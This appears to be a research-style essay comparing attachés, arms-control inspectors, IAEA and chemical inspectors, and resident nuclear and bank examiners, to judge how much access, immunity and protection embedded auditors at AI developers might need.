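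This difference decided a UK Supreme Court case in 2017, five years before the court ruled on Basfar. The allegations were similar, but this diplomat's posting had ended during the litigation, so the court did not need to settle the meaning of "commercial activity". The judges held unanimously that he had not employed or mistreated the worker on behalf of Saudi Arabia, and his remaining immunity therefore did not protect him from the claim.

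### An attaché photographs a restricted base

In February 1985 Polish police stopped the American military attaché, Colonel Frederick Myer, and his wife Barbara at a roadblock north of Warsaw. A government spokesman said the couple had ignored warning signs and taken photographs from their car in a prohibited military zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Expels U.S. Attache on Military Spying charge* (1985). He said they locked the windows at the roadblock, covered themselves with a blanket and made V-signs at the police. By his account, they identified themselves only at a police station.

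If this account is right, Myer had broken the rules of a zone that Article 26 allowed Poland to close, and the police could stop the car and ask who was in it. The State Department's guidance lets American officers hold a suspect who claims immunity until they have confirmed the person's identity, and the Myers' refusal to show their cards would have given the Polish police a similar reason to hold them. The ICJ also accepted that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an offence, to prevent that particular crime. This would probably allow them to stop an attaché from taking more pictures. The American guidance is stricter. It requires either imminent danger to the public or a grave crime, and a few photographs might not qualify.

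Once the police knew who the Myers were, they had to let them go. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to Repair Polish Security Forces' Image Suspected in Ouster*, the State Department said the police held the couple incommunicado for six hours and subjected Barbara Myer to a degrading full-body search. Poland denied mistreating her but confirmed that women officers had searched her. The search alone would have breached the Convention, because an attaché's spouse has the same inviolability as the attaché.

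The spokesman also said that the couple had six reels of exposed film with them, and described a developed frame showing a military installation. The police had no right to take the film, which was protected as Myer's property under Article 30 and arguably also as an embassy document under Article 24. The police could lawfully write down what they had seen and photograph the car from outside, which they did.

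Poland declared Myer persona non grata and gave him 48 hours to leave, though it could have protested or asked Washington to waive his immunity so that a court could try him. A host needs no evidence to expel a diplomat, so the film made no legal difference. Western diplomats in Warsaw told the newspaper that Myer had only done what all military attachés routinely do. They suspected that the government expelled him to repair the image of its security forces after a court convicted four secret police officers of murdering a priest. The diplomats were anonymous and hardly neutral, but Article 9 does not prevent an expulsion for such a reason.

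A host country may prefer to expel officials without publicity. In 2019 the United States quietly expelled two Chinese embassy officials who had entered a military base near Norfolk, Virginia, according to a New York Times report relayed by Axios (*NYT*, 2019).

The host can also prosecute anyone without immunity who helped the attaché. Xinhua's *Italy expels two Russian embassy staff over alleged espionage activities* (2026) reports that two former officers of Italy's domestic security department were already under arrest when Italy expelled two Russian attachés in July 2026. Prosecutors accused the officers of selling classified information to Russian contacts. A local source can thus be imprisoned over dealings that would only get the attaché expelled. Employees who confide in an AI auditor could likewise be more exposed than the auditor.

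The US government could have recalled Myer, disciplined him or waived his immunity, but it had little reason to punish an officer who may have been doing his job. Its spokesman declined to say whether Myer had been spying. Within minutes of receiving the expulsion order, the State Department gave Poland's military attaché, Colonel Zygmunt Szymanski, 48 hours to leave the United States. It also called off talks on a scientific agreement.

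Myer would have risked prosecution if he had returned to Poland as a tourist, because his immunity would then have covered only his official acts. If he took the photographs for the American armed forces, he could have argued that he acted on behalf of his state, which is the test the UK Supreme Court applies. A prosecutor could have answered that Article 3 allows a mission to gather information only by lawful means, so illegal photography was never one of Myer's functions. Shi argues that judges should give weight to the sending state's view in such a dispute, but that the host's courts make the final decision.

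## Have observers with immunity been stationed at military or industrial sites before?

Since the 1940s, states have let protected foreign observers work at or near their military and industrial sites, some of which belonged to private companies. In each case, governments or their military commanders agreed to admit the observers, and the companies had to accept the decision.

### Military liaison missions in Germany

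After the Second World War, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union occupied separate zones of Germany, and their commanders exchanged small missions to stay in contact. According to British committee minutes catalogued by History Commons, General Robertson and Marshal Zhukov agreed in principle to the British-Soviet exchange in February 1946. A written agreement followed that September, and the Americans and French signed similar ones in April 1947.

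The Soviet command issued 31 passes to the British mission (BRIXMIS), 18 to the French and 14 to the Americans. Soviet missions in the western zones got the same numbers of passes. A pass let its holder drive around the other side's zone without an escort, except in places where troops were stationed. The Soviet command also marked permanent restricted areas on a map and declared temporary ones, often during exercises. The agreements protected the missions' buildings from the host's authorities.

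The missions soon became a way to gather intelligence. Uniformed officers in marked cars followed convoys and photographed equipment across East Germany. Their work resembled an attaché's, but a military command accredited them rather than a government, and they could travel more freely than most attachés in the Soviet bloc. The missions lasted until German reunification in 1990, presumably because each side valued what its own officers saw.

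Their status did not always keep them safe. On 24 March 1985 Major Arthur Nicholson of the American mission was photographing a Soviet tank shed near Ludwigslust when a sentry shot him. Nicholson died at the scene. His driver, Sergeant Jessie Schatz, said Soviet soldiers kept him from giving first aid. The Soviet Union said Nicholson had entered a restricted area and ignored a warning. The United States denied both claims. The two governments kept their missions open, and in 1988 the Soviet defence minister expressed regret.

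The dispute was partly about where the restricted area began. Nicholson could prove his identity with a pass, but a sentry with a rifle decided on the spot whether he was allowed to be there.

### Soviet inspectors at a private factory in Utah

In 1988 the Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out a new arms control treaty. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had headed the American liaison mission and served as an attaché in the Soviet Union and France, according to the agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). Several of his inspectors had also been attachés in Moscow.

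The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Most inspections were short visits, but each side could also monitor one of the other's factories continuously. The Americans monitored a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, and the Soviets monitored a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules.

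Votkinsk was the harder case because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so the Americans needed to check that no SS-20 was leaving the plant disguised as an SS-25.

Hercules had made motors for the American Pershing II missile but stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. The treaty's negotiators included an American plant mainly to give both sides equal rights. The Hercules plant became the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

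Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at its site, for at least three years and at most 13. The monitoring would end early if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that looked like a banned type.

### What the inspectors could examine

The inspectors patrolled each plant's perimeter and checked what came out, but they could not enter. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set the rules.

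At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the Soviets could measure any of them on the way out. They had to let through any vehicle too small or too light to hold a Pershing II's longest stage. Larger loads had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post, and the Americans had to declare in advance whether each load contained a missile stage of that size. If the Americans said that a large container in a vehicle held no missile, they had to prove it.

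The American inspectors at Votkinsk could also pick a missile canister and have it opened, up to eight times a year. These checks would cover only some of the plant's output, but the Soviets could not know which canisters the inspectors would pick, so hiding an SS-20 in any of them was risky.

American officials did not want much broader rights. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director said that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no possibility of refusal, offered hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missile. He added that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was against American interests. Because the rights were reciprocal, each government had to consider what it was willing to show.

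### How the government brought Hercules in

Hercules was not a party to the treaty, and it seems to have disliked the idea at first. Harahan cites a June 1988 Washington Post story headlined "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming". The company had secrets to protect, since its Magna complex also made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman nuclear missiles.

Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, who led the inspection agency's staff at Magna, worked with Hercules to put a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the company had made Pershing motors. The fence kept the Soviets' attention on one part of the complex. The government also built the exit road. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security.

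American escorts accompanied the inspectors at the site, and the protocol required the escorts to include plant representatives. Lajoie told reporters that the escorts were there to make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more". A week before the Soviets were due, he praised the company's "cooperation", which Harahan notes came after a difficult start.

Hercules probably had little choice, because it made nuclear missile motors for the government that was asking for its help, and that government had made a binding promise to the Soviet Union. An AI developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers would have less to lose by refusing.

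The government also controlled where the inspectors went after work. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had predicted they would be trained intelligence agents and worried about other defence firms nearby, according to the Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*. The protocol let them travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, for leisure only and with their escorts' permission. The rules were later relaxed to let escorted inspectors visit all of Utah's national parks.

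The first 22 inspectors arrived in July 1988 to cheers from 13 schoolchildren who had helped make 1,000 paper cranes (Deseret News, *Utah welcomes Soviet inspectors*). They lived in Salt Lake City until April 1989, then moved to new apartments in West Jordan, about eight miles from the plant. The $1.6 million complex had a swimming pool and a tennis court, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans built it, and the Soviets paid for it under the treaty.

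Local people invited the inspectors to speak at clubs and join in sports. The Soviet team chief decided which invitations to accept, and American escorts went along. The inspectors were not allowed to visit private homes.

Life at Votkinsk was more confined. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who started there in 1991, wrote that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask permission a full day before leaving. The Soviets, and later the Russians, often refused.

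These restrictions would have ruined an attaché's work, which depends on contacts. The inspectors didn't need contacts because they only had to measure what left the plant. An embedded auditor who needs engineers to explain a training run is more like an attaché in this respect.

### Who had immunity under the INF Treaty

The negotiators took most of the inspectors' immunity directly from the Vienna Convention, so inspectors had nearly the same protection as an attaché. Inspectors at the two factories also had immunity for their homes and offices.

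The host had more control over inspectors than over diplomats in some ways. It could examine all their equipment on arrival and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. It could also decide where they went, "except as otherwise provided".

The two sides also exchanged lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors. For the factory posts, the host could reject a name within 20 days without giving a reason. After that, it could have an inspector removed if it determined that they had broken the inspection rules, committed a crime on its territory or been expelled before. The protection was limited because the host made this judgement itself, but it still needed grounds, whereas a state can expel a diplomat without any.

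Most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for Hughes Technical Services, a private contractor the inspection agency hired to run the monitoring equipment. Hughes supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors, including engineers, linguists and chefs. The protocol defined an inspector as anyone a government had designated and put on its list, so Hughes's employees had the same immunity as the colonels who led them.

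This is the closest precedent for giving immunity to the staff of an AI evaluation organisation, because Hughes's staff had diplomatic-style immunity while working for a private employer. But their immunity depended on the American government listing them and the Soviet government agreeing by treaty to honour the list.

The inspectors also could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission, even after they left the job. Their monthly factual report went to the two governments, and the host could add comments. This arrangement suited states that wanted to check on each other, but it would not give the public the independent findings that people now expect from AI auditors.

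### A dispute over an X-ray machine

The treaty gave the Americans the right to install an X-ray system called CargoScan at Votkinsk. It could measure a missile inside a closed canister, and the American government considered it essential. The machine was ready by January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, the storage of tapes and the joint operating procedures.

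On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the scanning system was operational. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the dispute.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets said they were taking the railcar away and that more would follow without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and used his right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

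The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts sent by the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to meet the Soviet concerns. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars.

Peterson's immunity meant the Soviets could not arrest him for objecting, but it did not help him stop a train. He could look inside a canister only because the treaty gave him a second way to check, and he got his machine working only because his government took up the matter. If a developer cut off an embedded auditor's access, the auditor would likewise need another way to check and someone more powerful to appeal to.

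### How the monitoring ended

The INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001. In 13 years the United States had carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the American agency at Magna, told the Deseret News that the 13 years had "shown this type of thing can work". The company that by then owned the plant declined to comment.

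Fielding had a point, though her agency was hardly neutral. Foreign inspectors spent 13 years outside the working defence plant at Magna, and the arrangement held. But it was an easy test, since the plant had stopped making the banned motors before they came. Magna shows that a company can tolerate observers with immunity at its gate, but it offers little evidence of how a company would react if they found a violation.

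American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk after the Russians left Utah, according to the Arms Control Association. They worked under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, and counted and inspected every missile that left the factory. The Washington Times (2009) reported that by the time they left in 2009, Russia had built dozens of missiles while they were there, and the United States was building no new long-range missiles. Russia had less reason to continue accepting observers at its factory because it had none at an American one.

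### Nuclear inspectors and the right to refuse a name

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Unlike the INF inspectors, its staff work for an international body and inspect sites in many countries, including privately owned plants. The agency has an office, for example, at Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's reprocessing plant in Rokkasho, Japan.

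A state that signs the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons accepts inspections in general, but the agency still needs its consent for each inspector. The agency sends the state the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its board of governors. Under an additional protocol that many states have since signed, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

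During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", which the agency and the state agree on in advance for each plant. These are places where measurements, taken together, should be enough to account for the nuclear material. The agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend at a plant. The state may send its own officials with them, provided this does not delay the work.

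IAEA inspectors have narrower immunity than diplomats. A state may not arrest them or seize their papers, and they are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do as part of the job, but they have no general immunity for private acts. The director general can waive an inspector's immunity, and should do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's work.

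The consent rule can seriously weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's core group there, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi. Iran had a formal right to do this, so Grossi could protest but not overrule it. AI developers with a similar right could remove the auditors who knew their systems best while keeping the programme going.

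### Chemical inspectors and "managed access"

Chemical plants are perhaps the closest match for AI developers, because most are private and their owners have valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. The visits are usually short, with a limit of 96 hours at plants that handle the more sensitive of the two main groups of industrial chemicals and 24 hours at the others. Inspectors stayed much longer at the plants that destroyed chemical weapons, some of which private contractors ran.

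The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors. Anyone the state does not reject in writing within 30 days is accepted. A state may object to an inspector later, but once it has been told of an inspection, it cannot remove people from that team. A similar rule would prevent a developer with something to hide from removing auditors after learning of an inspection. Inspectors have nearly the full immunity of diplomats while they carry out their duties, and the OPCW's director general can waive it.

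The convention lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. Under a procedure called managed access, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present, and let inspectors pick a sample of buildings to enter instead of opening all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

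No state called a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this procedure has had little testing in a real dispute. Its logic is still useful because the host can hide secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question but can't use them to avoid answering it.

Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers. Evaluators would get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. Developers could keep evaluators physically apart from unrelated work and limit what they take off site. Trade secrets may be harder to separate from safety evidence at an AI developer, because the details of a training run may be both, whereas a chemist can test for one substance without learning the recipe for another.

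Member states have to make their companies cooperate. Under a 1998 US law, the government asks the owner for consent to an inspection and can seek a search warrant if the owner refuses. Because inspectors have immunity, a company ordinarily cannot sue one who leaks its secrets, so the law lets it seek damages from the US government instead.

### What the companies could refuse

| Observers | Who agreed to admit them | Their legal protection | What the host could keep from them |
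|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison missions | Military commanders | Passes and protected premises | Places with troops, and restricted areas |
| INF inspectors | The American and Soviet governments | Nearly full diplomatic immunity | The inside of the plant, and loads too small to hold a banned missile |
| IAEA inspectors | The state, by safeguards agreement | No arrest, and immunity for official acts | In routine inspections, anything beyond the strategic points and agreed records |
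| Chemical inspectors | The state, by joining the convention | Nearly full diplomatic immunity | In challenge inspections, unrelated secrets, if it can show compliance another way |

None of the private companies could keep inspectors out by refusing, because their governments had already promised other states that inspectors would come. Hercules could only negotiate over details such as fences, and a chemical company can insist on a warrant. The governments also took on much of the burden of protecting the companies, by providing escorts and, in the American chemical law, a way to claim damages. A developer that admits auditors by contract today has no treaty obliging it to do so and no government support if an auditor leaks information.

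The inspectors with the strongest immunity also had tightly limited access. At Magna they measured trucks, and at chemical plants they look for particular chemicals. Embedded AI auditors, by contrast, are supposed to read internal messages and question staff about whatever seems important. These precedents support immunity for people who check a few agreed things at a private site, but they give much less support for immunity for people who may look almost anywhere, because such people could do a company far more harm and it could not sue them.

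## What do resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks achieve without diplomatic immunity?

A government can also place officials inside private companies without a treaty or diplomatic immunity. The United States does this at every operating nuclear power plant and at its largest banks. These officials see more of their host than an attaché or an arms inspector does, and the host cannot expel them. They have still missed serious problems, sometimes when the evidence was available to them.

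### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants, and they typically live nearby. The programme began before the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although people often trace it to that accident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a trial in June 1974, and the NRC assigned its first 20 permanent residents in 1978. Until then, inspectors had travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a report on the early programme.

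The Three Mile Island accident initially held back the NRC's resident inspector programme. According to NRC staffing figures, 40 residents were on site in September 1979 instead of the planned 49, partly because the agency had sent people to deal with the accident. But the accident also persuaded the NRC to expand the programme faster, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, by its own count. Its current inspection manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, says in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that the United States is the only country that requires at least two full-time residents at every plant.

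A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70 (as reproduced by FindLaw), requires the plant's owner to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. The NRC brings its own communications equipment, so inspectors do not have to send their findings through the plant's systems. The owner must also give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the safety and security rules. Staff at a power reactor may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived.

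These rules give residents something close to the employee-like access that AI evaluators want.

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether anything worries them. Workers can also bring them allegations. The NRC expects at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the plant cannot predict. It publishes the results in quarterly reports, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*.

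### How the NRC tries to prevent capture

The NRC (1997) described objectivity as a primary concern since the programme began, and it has several rules to protect it.

An NRC resident inspector may stay at one plant for up to ten years. The limit was seven until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it because they were struggling to fill the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). Commissioner Hanson had complained that the old limit forced inspectors to move at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). Former residents do not normally return to the same plant, and can do so only after at least four years in other posts. A US Air Force attaché must leave the host country after four years at most. The NRC accepts a greater risk of capture to get inspectors who know the plant and are willing to take the job.

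The agency also discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors.

Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, where they can see how others do things. A manager should watch each of them at work once a year and must assess their objectivity in writing. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so it also worries about inspectors who are too hostile. Senior managers ask plant executives for feedback on inspections, which could expose an unfair inspector but also lets executives complain about a strict one.

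### Evidence that nuclear inspectors find problems

American nuclear plants have become safer since 2000, according to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The annual number of events that raised the risk of a serious accident fell by about 60%. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s.

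These figures don't show how much resident inspectors contributed. Every plant had resident inspectors throughout the period, so there is no comparison group. The staff also give much of the credit to better equipment and maintenance.

Among problems of very low safety significance at nuclear plants, the number that NRC inspectors discovered reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The number that came to light only when they disrupted equipment or operations, which the NRC classifies separately, changed much less. This suggests that the plants still had problems in 2020 and inspectors were catching fewer of them. The comparison is imperfect because it includes visiting inspectors as well as resident ones, and the NRC had also changed how it decided which problems were worth recording.

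An unnamed NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that plants had missed. The agency was considering cuts to inspections at the time, so the employee had some reason to stress their value.

The NRC's commissioners approved cuts to routine inspection in March 2026 (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Together with earlier changes and a separate proposal on security inspections, the cuts reduce routine inspection by 38%, from 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. But the staff who designed them assumed from the start that every plant would keep at least two resident inspectors, because daily observation helps the agency notice problems early and respond quickly. After extra training, residents will also take over some work from visiting specialists.

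### The corrosion that residents saw at Davis-Besse

That training matters because residents have to recognise what they are looking at. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressurised water.

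Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, found in a 2004 report on the case that the resident inspectors had known about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air filters clogged with it. They did not realise that these could be signs of serious corrosion, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

The plant's operator also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency.

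NRC headquarters had another chance to catch the problem. In autumn 2001, worried about cracks in similar reactors, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2002 that they did so largely to limit the operator's costs. Officials who did not work at the plant therefore showed the clearest leniency in the case, and moving the resident inspectors out would not have prevented it.

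The routine review of boric acid corrosion will continue, but the 2026 staff paper recommends spending fewer hours on it, citing survey data and the industry's performance.

### Examiners inside the largest banks

Banks have had government examiners for much longer than nuclear plants have. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, its examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question the bank's officers and agents under oath. The OCC has stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks, though the statute does not require examiners to work on site.

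The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own the banks. In 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay by the AI governance researcher Michael Bennett. Supervisors can demand almost any document and attend internal meetings, but they spend most of their time reading the banks' regular reports, some of which arrive daily. They mainly aim to judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and they look more closely at the underlying data when something seems wrong.

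Another statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), bars senior examiners from paid work for a bank they examined, or its parent company, for one year after they leave the regulator. It covers anyone who was the bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year at the regulator. Violators can face a ban from the industry of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The bar is narrow, since it allows senior examiners to go straight to a rival bank and doesn't cover junior examiners.

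### How JPMorgan's examiners missed the "London Whale"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, which were very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan at the time.

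A Senate subcommittee reviewed JPMorgan's internal records and interviewed its staff and regulators. Its 2013 report found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had not told the agency when the portfolio tripled in size in early 2012. The examiners also overlooked warnings in the reports they did receive. The investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, but the OCC did not investigate. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the agency asked the bank about them and at first accepted its assurances.

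The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, had noticed risks in the investment office years earlier. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned to examine the office but never did. This was partly because staff who knew about the issue moved on during a reorganisation in 2011. Rotating staff can reduce capture, but in this case turnover left the supervisors without knowledge they needed.

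The law was more effective after the losses than before them. In 2013 American and British regulators fined JPMorgan $920 million, and the bank admitted wrongdoing in its settlement with one of the regulators.

### Capture at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. He and a team of New York Fed staff interviewed about two dozen people. His 2009 report described a culture in which employees sought consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and deferred to the banks they supervised. One interviewee said of an on-site team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

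Beim's report is the most direct testimony about how sharing a building affects supervisors, but it draws on a few interviews at one institution that already blamed itself. It did not compare on-site teams with remote ones. Much of what it described, such as the fear of speaking up, concerned relations inside the New York Fed.

He recommended hiring people who would speak their minds. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked on the team supervising Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. She sued in 2013, but the courts threw out her case on legal grounds without deciding the facts.

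Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", and the team then discussed how hard to press the bank about it. The recordings support Beim's account of cautious supervisors, but they don't establish why she lost her job. Goldman did not employ her, so it could not have dismissed her, and an auditor who is similarly safe from the host may still need protection from their own employer.

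### Research on attention, distance and rotation

Economists have found that close supervision usually makes banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks of the same size that ranked differently within their Federal Reserve districts, since supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district. The more closely supervised banks made lower-risk loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

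In 1983 a regulator of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its supervisory staff left. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks and were more likely to fail than similar ones elsewhere (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021). Similarly, when regulators closed local field offices, the banks that had dealt with them paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021).

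Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the study compares agencies rather than individual examiners, it supports giving a company two overseers more than it supports any particular limit on how long an examiner stays.

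None of these studies compares an examiner who has a desk in the bank with an equally attentive one who works elsewhere.

### Does the desk matter?

Bennett argues that residence is only one possible feature of what he calls dedicated continuous supervision, though he grants that the image of an inspector living beside a reactor is powerful. In this system, supervisors have broad rights to information, which they receive continuously, and discretion over what to investigate. They concentrate on one company long enough to understand it.

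He thinks it makes sense to station inspectors at nuclear plants because of the physical equipment there, whereas financial supervisors can do almost everything remotely. British bank regulators mostly do not station staff at banks. He expects AI to be more like finance, with supervisors needing to work on site mainly when they examine a model's internal workings, for security reasons.

Davis-Besse and the London Whale mostly support Bennett's view. The resident inspectors at the Ohio plant were close enough to see the deposits there but lacked the expertise to interpret them, and 65 examiners at JPMorgan failed to act on reports they could have read anywhere. But those examiners were also dedicated to one bank and received a continuous flow of information, as Bennett prefers, so his system failed too. He argues that companies have reason to cooperate because a supervisor who suspects them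 of hiding something will investigate more deeply, but JPMorgan held back information for months without triggering such an investigation.

The NRC more strongly prefers on-site inspection. Its manual calls this the "most effective and preferred" method, although the agency has allowed remote inspections since March 2026 when documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. An on-site office is most useful when the host controls which records leave the site.

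Bennett accepts that his system makes capture worse, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret. He takes a list of remedies from Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. It includes moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, cooling-off periods of several years, overlapping agencies, appointing someone to argue against the team's view, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. This last remedy could work well for AI, since a weak monitoring system at one developer would stand out beside a stronger one at another.

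His proposal assumes a regulator with legal powers, which embedded AI auditors do not have. A supervisor with those powers can still demand documents after leaving the building, but an auditor who is there by invitation may learn very little after leaving.

### Why these officials do not need diplomatic status

An attaché needs immunity because the host country runs the police and the courts. A bank or power company cannot arrest the inspector it hosts. The federal government could prosecute the inspector, but it is also the inspector's employer.

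The law also compels the company to let inspectors in. If a nuclear plant shut out a resident inspector, the NRC could fine it or suspend its licence. Anyone who corruptly obstructs a federal bank examination commits a crime. Each agency appoints its own inspectors and decides when they leave. Regulated companies usually cover much of the cost, but they pay their fees to the agency and cannot withhold them from an inspector they dislike.

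US law protects inspectors' official acts. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, if a company sues a federal employee for careless or wrongful conduct at work, the government generally takes the employee's place as defendant, and the company may then find it hard to win. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the chairman of a failed savings institution sought $100 million over how regulators had intervened in its business. The Supreme Court ruled that the law shielded the kind of policy judgements they had made. The government has also not agreed to be sued for libel or slander, so a company cannot get damages that way for a critical inspection report.

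Resident inspectors have, in effect, a limited functional immunity from lawsuits. A resident who drives drunk on the way home can still be tried. An official who leaks a company's trade secrets can go to prison, so companies can show inspectors sensitive material with some confidence. An AI auditor working under a contract has no comparable protection from lawsuits, and the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

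Plant owners cannot send a resident inspector home, but companies can still use politics to weaken inspections, because Congress and the president can change how much residents are required to inspect. The NRC's 2026 cuts followed an act of Congress and an executive order to reduce "unnecessary burdens", and its staff considered letters from the Nuclear Energy Institute when they drew up the changes. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

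## What can auditors inside AI developers see today, and what would they need to see?

Auditors who work inside an AI developer today see only the models, records and sometimes staff that the company selects for each visit. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, have a right under federal regulation to walk into the control room. The visits to AI developers whose length is public have lasted between six days and four months.

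### What evaluators could see from outside

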